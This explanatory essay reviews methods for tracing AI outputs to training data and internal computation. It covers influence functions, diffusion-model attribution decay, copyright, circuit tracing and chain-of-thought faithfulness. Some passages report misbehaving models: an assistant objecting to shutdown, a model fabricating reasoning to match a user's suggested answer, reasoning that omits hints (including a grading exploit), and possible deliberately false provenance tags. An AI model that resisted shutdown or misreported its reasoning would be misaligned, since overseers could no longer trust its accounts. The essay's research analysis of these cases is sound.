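Another task was to find the training examples behind a fact. Jiao and colleagues swapped names in the examples (for example, Google for Microsoft) so that matching words would not be enough. Keyword search fell far behind, and they conclude that attribution methods beat simple ones. On the largest model, though, the best gradient method found 62.6% of the relevant examples, compared with 62.5% for comparing representations.

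### Objections and replies

The derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss is convex, with a single minimum, and that training has reached it. A neural network's loss has many local minima, and training normally stops before reaching any of them. Removing an example could move training toward a different minimum, which can't be predicted from the slope of the loss at the end of training.

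MAGIC follows the path that training took instead of assuming where it ended. This works for fine-tuning, but Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) found in *MathaMAGICal* that it fails over a whole training run from scratch. They trained small language models on web text and arithmetic. In an 86-million-parameter model, the running slope grew by at least 0.4% with each step backward, enough to multiply it by about 10⁵³ over 30,518 steps. Nearly 45% of the scores overflowed. Capping the growth kept the scores finite, but their correlation with the results of retraining was only about 0.2, which is close to guessing.

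The method worked well over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues started a larger model from saved checkpoints and attributed only the next 100 steps. The correlation was at least 0.86 in all four stretches they tried, and 0.99 in three of them. In the smaller model, the correlation fell to −0.08 over a stretch of 400 steps, although they had also reduced the batch size, which lowers accuracy too.

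Part of the error comes from assuming the wrong training procedure. Most methods that follow the training path assume plain gradient steps, but developers nearly always use AdamW, which carries momentum over from earlier steps and scales the step for each parameter separately. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*. They compared the estimates with a limited form of leave-one-out, in which they dropped an example from one training step and reran the rest of training. With the correction, the correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.83 at a typical setting for GPT-2. For Llama 3.2-1B, it rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest. Larger steps and longer runs both made the estimates worse. Developers choose these settings to get a good model, so an auditor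 will often have to work with settings that make the estimates less accurate.

A second difficulty is that commercial chat models go through several stages of training, while most attribution covers only one. The assistant that objected to being shut down had been fine-tuned, but Grosse and colleagues computed influence only for the pretrained model. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the formula across stages. However, its accuracy was compared with that of other methods on only a single stage and about 1.6 million analyzed parameters, far fewer than a commercial chatbot has.

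Training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, so two runs on the same data give different models. Some of the difference between a model trained with an example and one trained without it therefore comes from this randomness, not from the example. Ilyas and Engstrom reply that one can fix the starting parameters and the order, and ask what this particular model would have done without the example. That question has an exact answer, and it is the novelist's question, since she cares about the model that exists.

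But the answer may hold only for that model. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, and the rankings were almost uncorrelated (between −0.01 and 0.09). Patterns across kinds of data did carry over. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts appeared among the extreme scores, both helpful and harmful, more than twice as often as their share of the data would predict. When Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked examples from a stretch of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random deletions. The test problems had the same format as the worked examples, which may explain some of the drop. Still, a finding that the model needed worked examples could hold in a second training run, while a finding that it needed one particular example probably wouldn't.

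### What to demand of a ranked list

If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, its developer might give an auditor a list of the ten training documents rated most influential on the answer. The auditor should first ask which data the developer searched. If the developer scored only a tenth of the pretraining data and none of the fine-tuning data, the document most responsible may not have been scored. The auditor also needs to know what quantity the scores estimate, because a document can change the loss on an answer without changing the advice.

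Next she should ask for a retraining result from this model, not from a small one in the paper that introduced the method. The most relevant experiment is to remove the listed documents, retrain with the same seed and data order, and compare the new answer with the one produced after removing ten random documents instead. If the advice comes from fine-tuning, the developer only has to repeat that stage. If it comes from pretraining, the best available check may be to restart from a saved checkpoint and repeat a short stretch, which tests only the documents in that stretch. The developer should report the predicted and actual sizes of the change as well as the correlation. If removing all ten listed documents makes no difference, the list hasn't explained the answer, though the training data may still have affected it.

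She should also ask for the same experiment with the top ten documents from a keyword search and the top ten from a comparison of representations. If removing those changes the answer just as much, the more elaborate scores have added nothing. If the developer claims that documents of this kind cause bad advice, she should ask to see the result repeated with other random seeds and on whole categories of documents.

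All this assumes that the developer runs the experiments honestly. Karchmer and colleagues have designed a protocol for cases where it might not. If the developer can't or won't retrain anything, the auditor can still read the ten documents and may well find the dangerous advice in one of them. That would give her a candidate source, as a text search would have.

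## When removing any single training example changes nothing

Suppose the developer removes the ten listed documents and retrains the model, but the answer stays the same. The list may be bad, but there may also be no better one, because in a large training set each item can be unnecessary on its own. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, argue that image generators trained on enough data often produce pictures that would stay the same if any single training item were removed, and that such pictures can't be attributed to any one item.

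Researchers studied diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. They built models with removable parts so that they could remove each training example in turn without retraining.

### How a diffusion ensemble works

A diffusion ensemble is a set of separately trained diffusion models that generate a picture together. Most of Dai and Gifford's ensembles had 22 components, each trained on about half of the training images. At every step, each component predicts the noise in the current picture, and the software averages the predictions. To remove a training image, the researchers switch off every component trained on it and generate the picture again from the same starting noise and the same prompt, if there is one.

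Switching off half the components could easily remove other images as well. To prevent this, Dai and Gifford give each image its own combination of components. With four components and six images, it could look like this:

| Image | Components trained on it |
|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 |
| B | 1 and 3 |
| C | 1 and 4 |
| D | 2 and 3 |
| E | 2 and 4 |
| F | 3 and 4 |

Removing image A means switching off components 1 and 2. Components 3 and 4 trained on all five other images between them, so only A is removed. This works for any number of components, as long as every image is assigned the same number of them and no two images share the same combination. With 22 components and 11 per image, there are 705,432 combinations, more than enough for every dataset in the study.

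The remaining components never trained on A, so its influence is exactly zero. But the ensemble has also lost half its components, which contributes to the change in the picture. This probably makes single images look more influential than they are, so a small change is convincing evidence that A was unnecessary. It also complicates comparisons between datasets of different sizes, because components trained on different halves of a large dataset may well agree more than components trained on halves of a small one. If so, switching off half of them would change the picture less as the dataset grows, whatever the influence of a single image.

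### The counterfactual radius

For a generated picture y, let y₋ᵢ be the picture that the ensemble generates without item i, and let d be a measure of how different two pictures are. The counterfactual radius is the largest change that any single removal causes:

CR(y) = max over i of d(y, y₋ᵢ)

If removing each of three items in turn changes the picture by 2, 9 and 3, the radius is 9. A small radius means that the picture would have been nearly the same whichever single item was removed. Dai and Gifford measured the difference both pixel by pixel and with OpenCLIP, a neural network whose embeddings represent what a picture shows.

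They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections. The average radius shrank as the training set grew, a decline they call attribution decay. It roughly followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in data divided the radius by about the same factor. The power law fit better for pixels (an R² of 0.85, where 1 is perfect) than for content (0.59).

In six ensembles, each item was every photograph of one person, and in two it was every work by one artist. A model trained on 1,336 artworks generated a picture that most resembled *Man in Prayer*, a 15th-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Without Campin's works, the model generated a clearly different picture. A model trained on 50,000 artworks generated a picture that most resembled a landscape by Thomas Jones, and removing all of Jones's works hardly changed it.

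The evidence about artists is more limited than the evidence about single images because it comes from only two ensembles, one trained on faces from artworks and the other on paintings of many kinds. The text-prompted models showed the same decay, but they were trained on photographs of celebrities. The study therefore doesn't test prompts for a picture in a named painter's style, which is the case that would matter most to the painter.

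Some of the decay could occur simply because one image is a larger share of 256 than of 8,192. To rule this out, Dai and Gifford divided a collection of handwritten digits into 96 random groups and removed one group at a time, so the share removed stayed at about 1%. The radius still fell as the training set grew.

They also checked whether the decay was a side effect of switching off components. They trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on sets of 256 and 1,024 images of digits, one model on each full set and one with each image left out. The radius was again smaller for the larger set, and they found the same with small pictures of clothing. This suggests that the decay isn't just a product of the ensemble, though they tested only very simple pictures and a fourfold increase in data.

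A radius of exactly zero is possible but rare. In a model that generated digits from pure black and white pixels, 14 of 3,731 pictures stayed identical after every removal. Each removal took out one of 190 groups, or about 316 training images, according to an earlier version of the work, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024). For any other picture, someone has to decide how small the radius must be for the picture to count as unattributable.

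### From no individual effect to no attribution

Dai argues in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) that a piece of data didn't affect the output if removing it leaves the output unchanged, and that if this is true of every piece, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any of them.

The argument is right that a picture doesn't depend on any single item if it stays the same whichever item is removed. But an item could still have affected the picture. Removing either memo about the Thursday meeting changed almost nothing, even though the model needed one of them.

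Training examples can jointly affect an output in very different ways. Suppose the brightness of a patch in a picture is the average brightness of 1,000 training images. Each image has a tiny effect, but removing half of them could change the patch a lot. Now suppose the patch is bright as long as at least one of 1,000 bright images remains. Removing 999 of them does nothing, but removing the last one changes the patch completely. In both cases, removing any single image from the full set has almost no effect.

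Dai and Gifford suspect that real datasets are closer to the second case, with the important features repeated across many images. If so, they note, removing duplicates from a training set might make outputs easier to attribute. They offer this as a conjecture and didn't test it, which would require removing larger and larger combinations of related sources. They also say that their result concerns single images, people and artists, and leaves other kinds of attribution open.

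Redundancy also means that removing an artist's work from the training data may not remove the artist's influence. Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, asks whether a generator could still produce something like David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* if the training data contained none of his work. Dai calls the scenario speculative but says that parodies and other traces of the painting could be enough. Those traces exist only because Hockney painted it, so removing his files shows what a model would generate from everyone else's files, including imitations, not what it would generate if he had never painted.

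The same problem affects the study's test of resemblance. Dai and Gifford attributed each generated picture to the most similar training image, removed the item it belonged to, and generated the picture again. If the new picture was still closest to the removed item, they counted the attribution as false. Their false attribution rate is

p₁ / p₂

where p₁ is the share of attributions that stay the same after this removal, and p₂ is the share that stay the same after removing a random other item. If p₁ is 60% and p₂ is 80%, the rate is 75%. It rose as training sets grew. In Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, Paul Melcher, who has worked in image licensing for over 20 years, concludes that in models trained on tens of thousands of images the closest match is almost never the actual cause. That follows only if a cause has to be irreplaceable. The model may have learned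 from the closest match and from twenty paintings like it.

### Copies, commercial models and language models

Attribution decay describes average behavior. Dai and Gifford note that generators trained on about a billion images still produce near-identical copies of training images, at a rate of roughly one in a million. Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* therefore goes too far when it reports that removing an artist's work from the training data wouldn't change even an output that looks exactly like that work.

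As a remedy, Dai and Gifford propose generating pictures until one has a small enough radius. They say this guarantees an unattributable picture. Gifford told MIT that companies need to adopt such methods before they can claim their outputs aren't derivative.

This filter would miss some of the most obvious copies. Suppose a training set contains the same news photograph 500 times, in various sizes and crops, and the generator reproduces it. Removing one file leaves 499, so the output barely changes and the radius is small. The output would pass the filter, although anyone could see which photograph it copies. Melcher points out that ablation removes a file, not the work. To catch the copy, someone would first have to find all 500 files and treat them as one item, and the obvious way to find them is by resemblance.

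A company also can't apply this filter to an ordinary generator, which has no components to switch off. The company would have to train a new model as an ensemble. The ensembles in the study produced pictures of about the same quality as ordinary models trained on the same data, but they may copy less. Only half of the components trained on any given image, and averaging in the other half's predictions could blur a copy.

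Scale is another gap, since a billion images is about 6,000 times the largest training set in the study. The 2024 version extrapolated the trend to 100 million images and predicted changes too small to notice. That seems plausible for a typical picture, but people sue over particular pictures, often ones that look copied.

Whether language models show the same decay is an open question. Dai and Gifford expect that they might, because redundancy is a property of the data. This is easier to believe for a widely repeated fact, like Berlin being the capital of Germany, than for one that appears in only one document. *Kriza pomnjenja umetne inteligence*, a Slovenian version of Reisner's reporting for The Atlantic, describes an experiment in which Claude reproduced *The Great Gatsby* almost in full. If the training data held many copies of the novel, removing one might change nothing, and the output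 would still be a copy.

### What removing a whole group can measure

If single removals have no visible effect, an analyst can remove more at once. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, ask how a model would treat a generated picture if a whole group of training images, such as an artistic style, had been absent. The score of group k for picture x is

B(x; full model) − B(x; model without group k)

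Here B is a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the picture. This bound is much easier to compute than the probability itself. A positive score means the model accounts for the picture better with the group than without it.

Retraining the model without each group in turn would give the reference answer. GUDA approximates it by unlearning, which means training the full model a little further to remove a group's influence. When the model receives a noisy image from that group, this extra training steers it toward similar images from other groups. A second loss term keeps the model's behavior on those other groups close to the original. For models that take text prompts, GUDA keeps the subject of the prompt and swaps the description of the style. After making one altered model per group, GUDA can score any number of pictures.

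On CIFAR-10, where the groups were the ten object classes, GUDA and retraining agreed on the most influential group for 72.7% of 2,048 generated pictures. Comparing pictures by similarity agreed with retraining 66.2% of the time, and the best gradient method, which added up scores for single images, reached 71.6%. GUDA was barely more accurate than the gradient method, but it took about two hours, compared with 35 for the gradient method and 208 for retraining.

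In a harder test, Murata and colleagues took Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public image generator, and trained it further on 60 artistic styles. They scored 16 of the styles, so guessing would find the top one about 6% of the time. GUDA found it for 45.6% of the pictures, and similarity found it for 33.8%. Both the full model and the retrained ones started from the public version of Stable Diffusion, so the test removed a style only from the later training, and the retrained models kept whatever the public version had already learned about it.

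These results don't contradict Dai and Gifford, because the groups are much larger than single images or artists. One class is a tenth of CIFAR-10, and one style is a sixtieth of the later training data. In the larger of the two artist datasets, each artist was one of 2,108. The best image attribution methods in the previous section were also shown to work by removing a thousand or more images per picture. Dai and Gifford expect that refining such methods won't make them work for single images or artists.

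GUDA always ranks some group first, even if removing that group would hardly change the picture. The order below the top few places is unreliable, and the rank correlation with retraining was only about 0.25 in both tests. A record label could reasonably use such a method to estimate which genre mattered most, but it shouldn't use the scores to divide royalties among sixty genres.

### Credit, payment and copyright

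A copyright plaintiff has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the output is substantially similar to it, as Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain. Dai and Gifford write that unattributability "ostensibly" refutes access, since the model could have produced the picture without the work. But a company that downloaded a painting and trained on it did have access to it, and their result shows at most that the model didn't need the painting to produce the picture.

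That could still be useful evidence. In a clean-room procedure, which Dai and Gifford cite as a precedent, engineers who have never seen a rival's code write their own version. If the two versions are alike, the similarity may have arisen without copying. An ablated model could provide the same kind of evidence about a picture, but only if the remaining training data contain no copies or close imitations of the plaintiff's work.

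Dai acknowledges an awkward consequence of the argument, telling Yavuz that "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is". He also notes that if every artist objected together, removing all their work would leave no model. The defense therefore works against each artist separately but not against all of them together.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that working attribution would show whether a similarity comes from copying or coincidence. He thinks the study gives reason to expect attribution to fail for the models people care about, so courts will need other ways to assess copying. Melcher goes further and advises creators to stop building cases on resemblance. That advice seems wrong for near-copies, where a long, detailed match makes coincidence very unlikely, as with the song lyrics in Munich. It is better advice for pictures that share only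 a style or subject with someone's work.

Two other legal arguments don't require tracing an output. One is that the training itself infringes, and Yavuz points out that the study doesn't clear companies of that. The other is market dilution, the claim that a flood of generated pictures destroys the market for human work. According to Melcher, two federal judges in California disagreed about it within days of each other in June 2025. Judge Alsup rejected the argument in a case against Anthropic. Judge Chhabria wrote that it would often decide such cases, but ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs hadn't built a record to support it. Geddes, in *The New Art Forgers*, objects that under this theory any new work that could substitute for an existing one might infringe, even if it copied nothing protected.

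Payment raises a different problem. Suppose a generated picture earns a dollar, and any one of 1,000 similar training images would have been enough to produce it. Paying each owner for the effect of removing their image alone would give all of them nothing. Paying by Shapley value would give each a tenth of a cent and distribute the whole dollar, but computing it exactly would take far too many removals. Bailey (2025), in *ARTificial*, quotes a legal essay's view that it is absurd to attribute one picture to the 5.85 billion images in the dataset behind Stable Diffusion. Khosrowi, Finn and Clark, in *Engaging the many-hands problem of generative-AI outputs*, accept that many people share in creating an output, and argue that credit should come in degrees, depending on what each person contributed. That principle is reasonable, but attribution decay makes it hard to measure how much each artist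 contributed.

Some artists want to be credited when a company trains on their work. In a separate article, Geddes distinguishes this wish from their wish not to have generated pictures in their style attributed to them. Credit for training doesn't depend on any particular output, so attribution decay doesn't weaken the case for it. A company could pay a fee for every work in the training set, whether or not removing that work would change a picture. Melcher argues that any such scheme requires the company to make signed records, before training begins, of what it licensed and what it took.

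## Reading the model's internal workings and its own account

The tests described so far change a model's input or training data and observe its output. Researchers with access to the parameters can also intervene partway through the computation, which may show how the model got from a question to its answer. Asking the model how it reached the answer is much easier, but someone then has to check its explanation.

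### From activations to an attribution graph

A single neuron typically takes part in many unrelated tasks, so neurons are less natural parts to examine than they seem. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get around this by training a second network to imitate the neurons of the first. The units of this second network are also called features, but they are internal to the computation, unlike the input features scored by SHAP or LIME. Training minimizes

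Σ over layers of ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × (penalty for active features)

where y is what the original neurons output at a layer, ŷ is the imitation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the penalty, only about a hundred features are active at each token. That is few enough for researchers to read the texts that activate a feature and give it a label such as "Texas". For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, the largest imitation had 30 million features.

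An attribution graph shows how the active features affect one another on a single prompt. The arrow from feature s to feature t has the weight

A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is how active s is and w is the strength of its connection to t. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose that a feature promoting the word "Austin" receives 1.5 from the "Texas" features, 0.8 from the "capital" features and 0.3 directly from the "Dallas" features (the numbers are invented). Its total input is 2.6, and more than half of that comes from "Texas".

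The sums are exact because the researchers hold the attention weights fixed and add an "error node" for everything the imitation gets wrong. These corrections guarantee that the outputs match, so the match doesn't show that the imitation computes the answer in the same way as the original model. Without the corrections, the best imitation of a small test model picked the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.

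Software then prunes the graph, typically removing nine-tenths of the nodes and losing about a fifth of the behavior the graph explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows can remain, so researchers group related features by hand.

### Testing the graph on the original model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The model could have memorized a similar sentence, or identified the state as Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas. The attribution graph contained both a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used both routes at once.

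The graph describes the imitation, not the original model, so the researchers tested the graph by changing the original model's activations. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, the model continued with something other than a capital. They also replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, which they had found by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model then answered "Sacramento".

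The replacement is better evidence than the suppression. Almost any damage to a network might stop it from writing "Austin", but random damage would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state the researchers had put in.

The same methods gave a less expected result for arithmetic. When asked for 36 + 59, the model computed along separate paths. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. Another used only the last digits, where a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 promoted answers ending in 5. The model combined these results to get 95.

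When the researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. People learn this method at school, but the graph showed a different one. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data and learned to add by a different process, so the two need not match. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't have exposed the mismatch, because the method the model described is correct and gives 95.

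### How often tracing works

The researchers say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, and they chose the published examples from the successes. They say that even in those examples they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

Many of the failures involve attention. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of features active just after the letter B in the list of options. It didn't show how the model picked 1945, because that happened in the attention weights, which the method holds fixed. A graph would have the same gap for an answer drawn from a retrieved document. It might show that "60 days" came from the tenant's lease without showing why the model used the lease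 rather than the landlord's letter.

Error nodes can also hide how the model reached its output. When the model refused a garbled request to write malicious software, nearly every node on the garbled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace why it refused. And the graphs normally leave out inactive features, even though a model may give an answer because something switched off the features that would have prevented that answer.

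The intervention tests are coarse too. The researchers usually change a whole group of features at once, try this at several layers, and use the one with the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues found that their graphs predicted the effects of an intervention reasonably well a few layers later, but much worse many layers later. So the tests give good evidence that "Texas" mattered to the answer, but they can't confirm every arrow in the graph.

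### Telling recall from reasoning and guessing

For provenance, these graphs are useful mainly because they can help distinguish an answer the model recalled from one it inferred or made up. The "Texas" step is evidence of inference. To study guessing, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays, and it answered "Basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognize, it apologized and said it couldn't find a record of him.

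The graphs suggest that the model declines to answer by default. Certain "can't answer" features are active whenever a user asks the assistant something, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, the model named a sport, apparently at random.

An analyst could look for the same features behind a suspicious answer, but they can be active when the model recognizes a name without knowing the fact. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline to answer. The researchers had to push the features well beyond their normal levels to get these effects,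 which they take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

Such a graph doesn't trace an output back to training documents. Like feature attribution, it starts from the tokens in the prompt and takes the parameters as given. The "Texas" feature is shown with passages about Texas, but in this study those passages came from public datasets and served only to label the feature. They aren't the texts from which the model learned about Texas. A graph may help to show that a model recalled "Berlin" from training, but looking for the source would still require training data attribution.

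### Concepts that a model can put into words

The addition case raises the question of which parts of a computation a model is able to report at all. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for them in newer Claude models. At each layer ℓ and each token, a model holds a long list of numbers, h_ℓ. The researchers measured how a small change in that list affects the final layer, at the same token and all later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

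J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying h_ℓ by J_ℓ and applying the step that normally turns the final layer into word scores gives a ranked list of words. The current state makes the model more likely to write these words, now or later, in an average context. The averaging is meant to pick out concepts the model could put into words if the occasion arose, rather than words that happen to be coming up in one particular text. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, and they use the term "J-space" for the activity that a few of its words can account for.

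The model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the lens showed "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the representation of "spider" for that of "ant", the answer changed to "6". They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, and the swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These are good results for a test that requires one specific answer, but on the other 30% to 46% of questions, either the lens missed the representation that mattered or the swap changed it too little.

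The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. For a second set of two-step questions, the researchers built a representation of each unspoken step without using the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part, which was much larger, did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also stopped the swap from affecting the J-space at later layers.

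In another experiment relevant to self-reports, the model read a passage in Spanish while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Different representations therefore determined which language the model reported and which language it wrote in. If this is common, a model could give a wrong account of its own processing because the relevant information never reaches the part it reports from.

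Anthropic's summary of the work lists simple factual recall among the things that don't involve the J-space, but the results are mixed. With the J-space suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge tests. On trivia questions where it had to write the answer itself, its score fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. So finding "spider" in the J-space is evidence that the model went through an intermediate step, but not finding such a concept doesn't show that it recalled the answer directly. The lens also has no entry for concepts that take more than one token to write, so it would miss many names of people and works.

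### Whether written reasoning mentions the hint

Many models now write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the answer because each token becomes input for the ones after it, but the text can also leave out factors that determined the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues traced one such case. The user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and mentioned working it out by hand and getting 4. The model can't compute that cosine. The graph showed that it divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's reasoning changed to arrive at the new one. On a problem the model could solve, the square root of 0.64, a wrong suggestion didn't change the result.

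Changing the suggestion requires no access to the model's internals, so researchers have run this kind of test on a much larger scale. According to the review in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues established the approach in 2023. They added biasing cues to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that the cues changed models' answers without appearing in the written reasoning.

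Chen and colleagues applied the test in 2025 to models trained to reason at length. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint had changed the answer. The score is

acknowledgment rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all answers that the hint changed

Young reports their results as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate a full account.

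Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models. Each one answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints included a user's opinion, information hidden in metadata, and a way to exploit the grading. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29% of the runs with a hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and the way it was trained predicted this rate better than its size did.

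The rate at which the models acknowledged hints also depended on the kind of hint. It was only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% for hints based on the user's opinion. An earlier experiment that Young cites found an even larger gap on logic puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint requires judgment. In related work, Young ran three automatic methods on the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints about the user's opinion, some of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. The gap between the best and worst models is too large to be explained by differences between methods, but comparing Young's rates with the 25% and 39% from the earlier study would be risky.

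Young also searched for keywords and found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. He infers that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it, but a keyword count can't establish that. A short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, and the reasoning can mention a hint without acknowledging that it affected the answer. Still, anyone who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint, even when the reasoning mentions it.

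*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) instead tests whether the answer depends on the written steps. It measures necessity by how often the answer changes when one step is missing. It covers 16 models, including closed ones that Young couldn't test. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, necessity was below 18%, and the paper calls their reasoning "decorative". Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 54% on school mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also did well, which the paper credits to reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good answers.

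"Decorative" may be too harsh. If two steps contain the same information, removing either one will change nothing, as with the two memos about the Thursday meeting. One of the tasks was to tell whether a film review is positive, and a model may need no steps for that. An account with high necessity can also be incomplete, because the answer may also depend on something the model doesn't mention. DeepSeek-R1 did well on this measure, but in Chen and colleagues' test it acknowledged only 39% of the hints that changed its answers.

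Real prompts seldom contain a planted hint, so there is usually no known cause to look for. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions instead. A model might answer yes when asked if one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked if the second is longer than the first, with plausible reasoning both times. At least one of those arguments must be wrong, and the model may have settled on "yes" before writing either. Models that reason at length did better on this test but still weren't entirely faithful.

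If the reasoning mentions a hint or a document, the reader therefore has a good lead on what influenced the answer, and can test it by removing that item and asking again. The lack of a mention is very little evidence that the item had no influence.

### Training a model to name its data

Ordinary models couldn't report which dataset taught them something even if their accounts were perfectly faithful, because nothing in training tells them where an example came from. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, add that information. Their procedure has three steps:

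1. Give each training dataset a tag, which is a new token in the model's vocabulary.
2. Train on two versions of every example. One is the ordinary question and answer. The other has a special marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer.
3. To trace an answer later, put the marker before the question. The model writes its answer and then a tag.

The training loss is

L = L_standard + β × L_debug

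where the two terms measure how badly the model predicts the ordinary and the tagged versions, and β sets how much the tagged version counts. Without the marker, users see no tags.

Mo and colleagues tried this on two open-weight models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 and Qwen 3. They trained both models further on five datasets, including medical conversations, questions about hazardous knowledge and facts about invented authors. On new questions from the same datasets, the models gave the right tag 95.9% and 95.7% of the time on average. A separate classifier with only a billion parameters did slightly better (98.0% and 98.6%), and a simple measure of word overlap did slightly worse (94.4% and 94.2%).

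That comparison is a reason for caution about what the tag means. The small classifier has no access to the larger model's parameters, so these scores can evidently be achieved by recognizing what kind of text each dataset contains, and the model may be doing the same. Mo and colleagues reply with a test in which the model could answer only with a single letter. The text-matching methods then had almost nothing to match and did very badly on some questions, while the model's tags stayed accurate. The researchers conclude that the model has learned true links between knowledge and its source. But the model still received the question, and a question about symptoms is enough to suggest the medical dataset.

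The test also counts a tag as right if it names the dataset that the question came from, whether or not the answer depended on that dataset. In the paper's results, Qwen 3 answered 77.1% of the hazardous-knowledge questions correctly before this training and 78.2% afterward. If both figures come from the same questions, it must have been right both times on at least 55% of them, so it didn't need the dataset to answer those. It still tagged every question with that dataset, and there was no tag for what it had learned in its original training.

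A test with two sources supports the same conclusion. Mo and colleagues trained the models on separate facts with separate tags, then asked questions that required combining two of them. They sampled ten outputs for each question and counted a success if both correct tags appeared among the ten, so extra wrong tags weren't penalized. The success rate was above 99% for both models, although they answered only 30% and 21% of these questions correctly. One would expect this gap if the tags depended mostly on the question.

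So the tag is a prediction, much like a citation that a model adds after writing an answer, and checking it requires a removal test. With five datasets and models of this size, the developer could retrain without each dataset in turn and see whether the tagged behavior disappears. Mo and colleagues didn't do this. Even unchecked, the tags could save a developer time. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer and tags it with one of fifty datasets, that dataset is a sensible place to start looking.

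The method doesn't help with existing models, because the tags have to be present during training. Mo and colleagues leave open whether it would work with millions of overlapping sources, as it would have to for the novelist's book to have its own tag. They also warn that someone could deliberately train a model to give false tags. A company could then credit a licensed dataset for what its model learned from pirated books, and a user who saw only the tag couldn't tell.

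## Checking provenance when the provider may be dishonest

A company that trains a model usually also runs the explanation method and decides what to publish, so it could mislead people in more ways than by giving a false dataset tag. A bank that refuses a loan has a reason to give the applicant an explanation she can't use against it. A company that pays data owners according to how much their data influences its model has a reason to report low influence scores.

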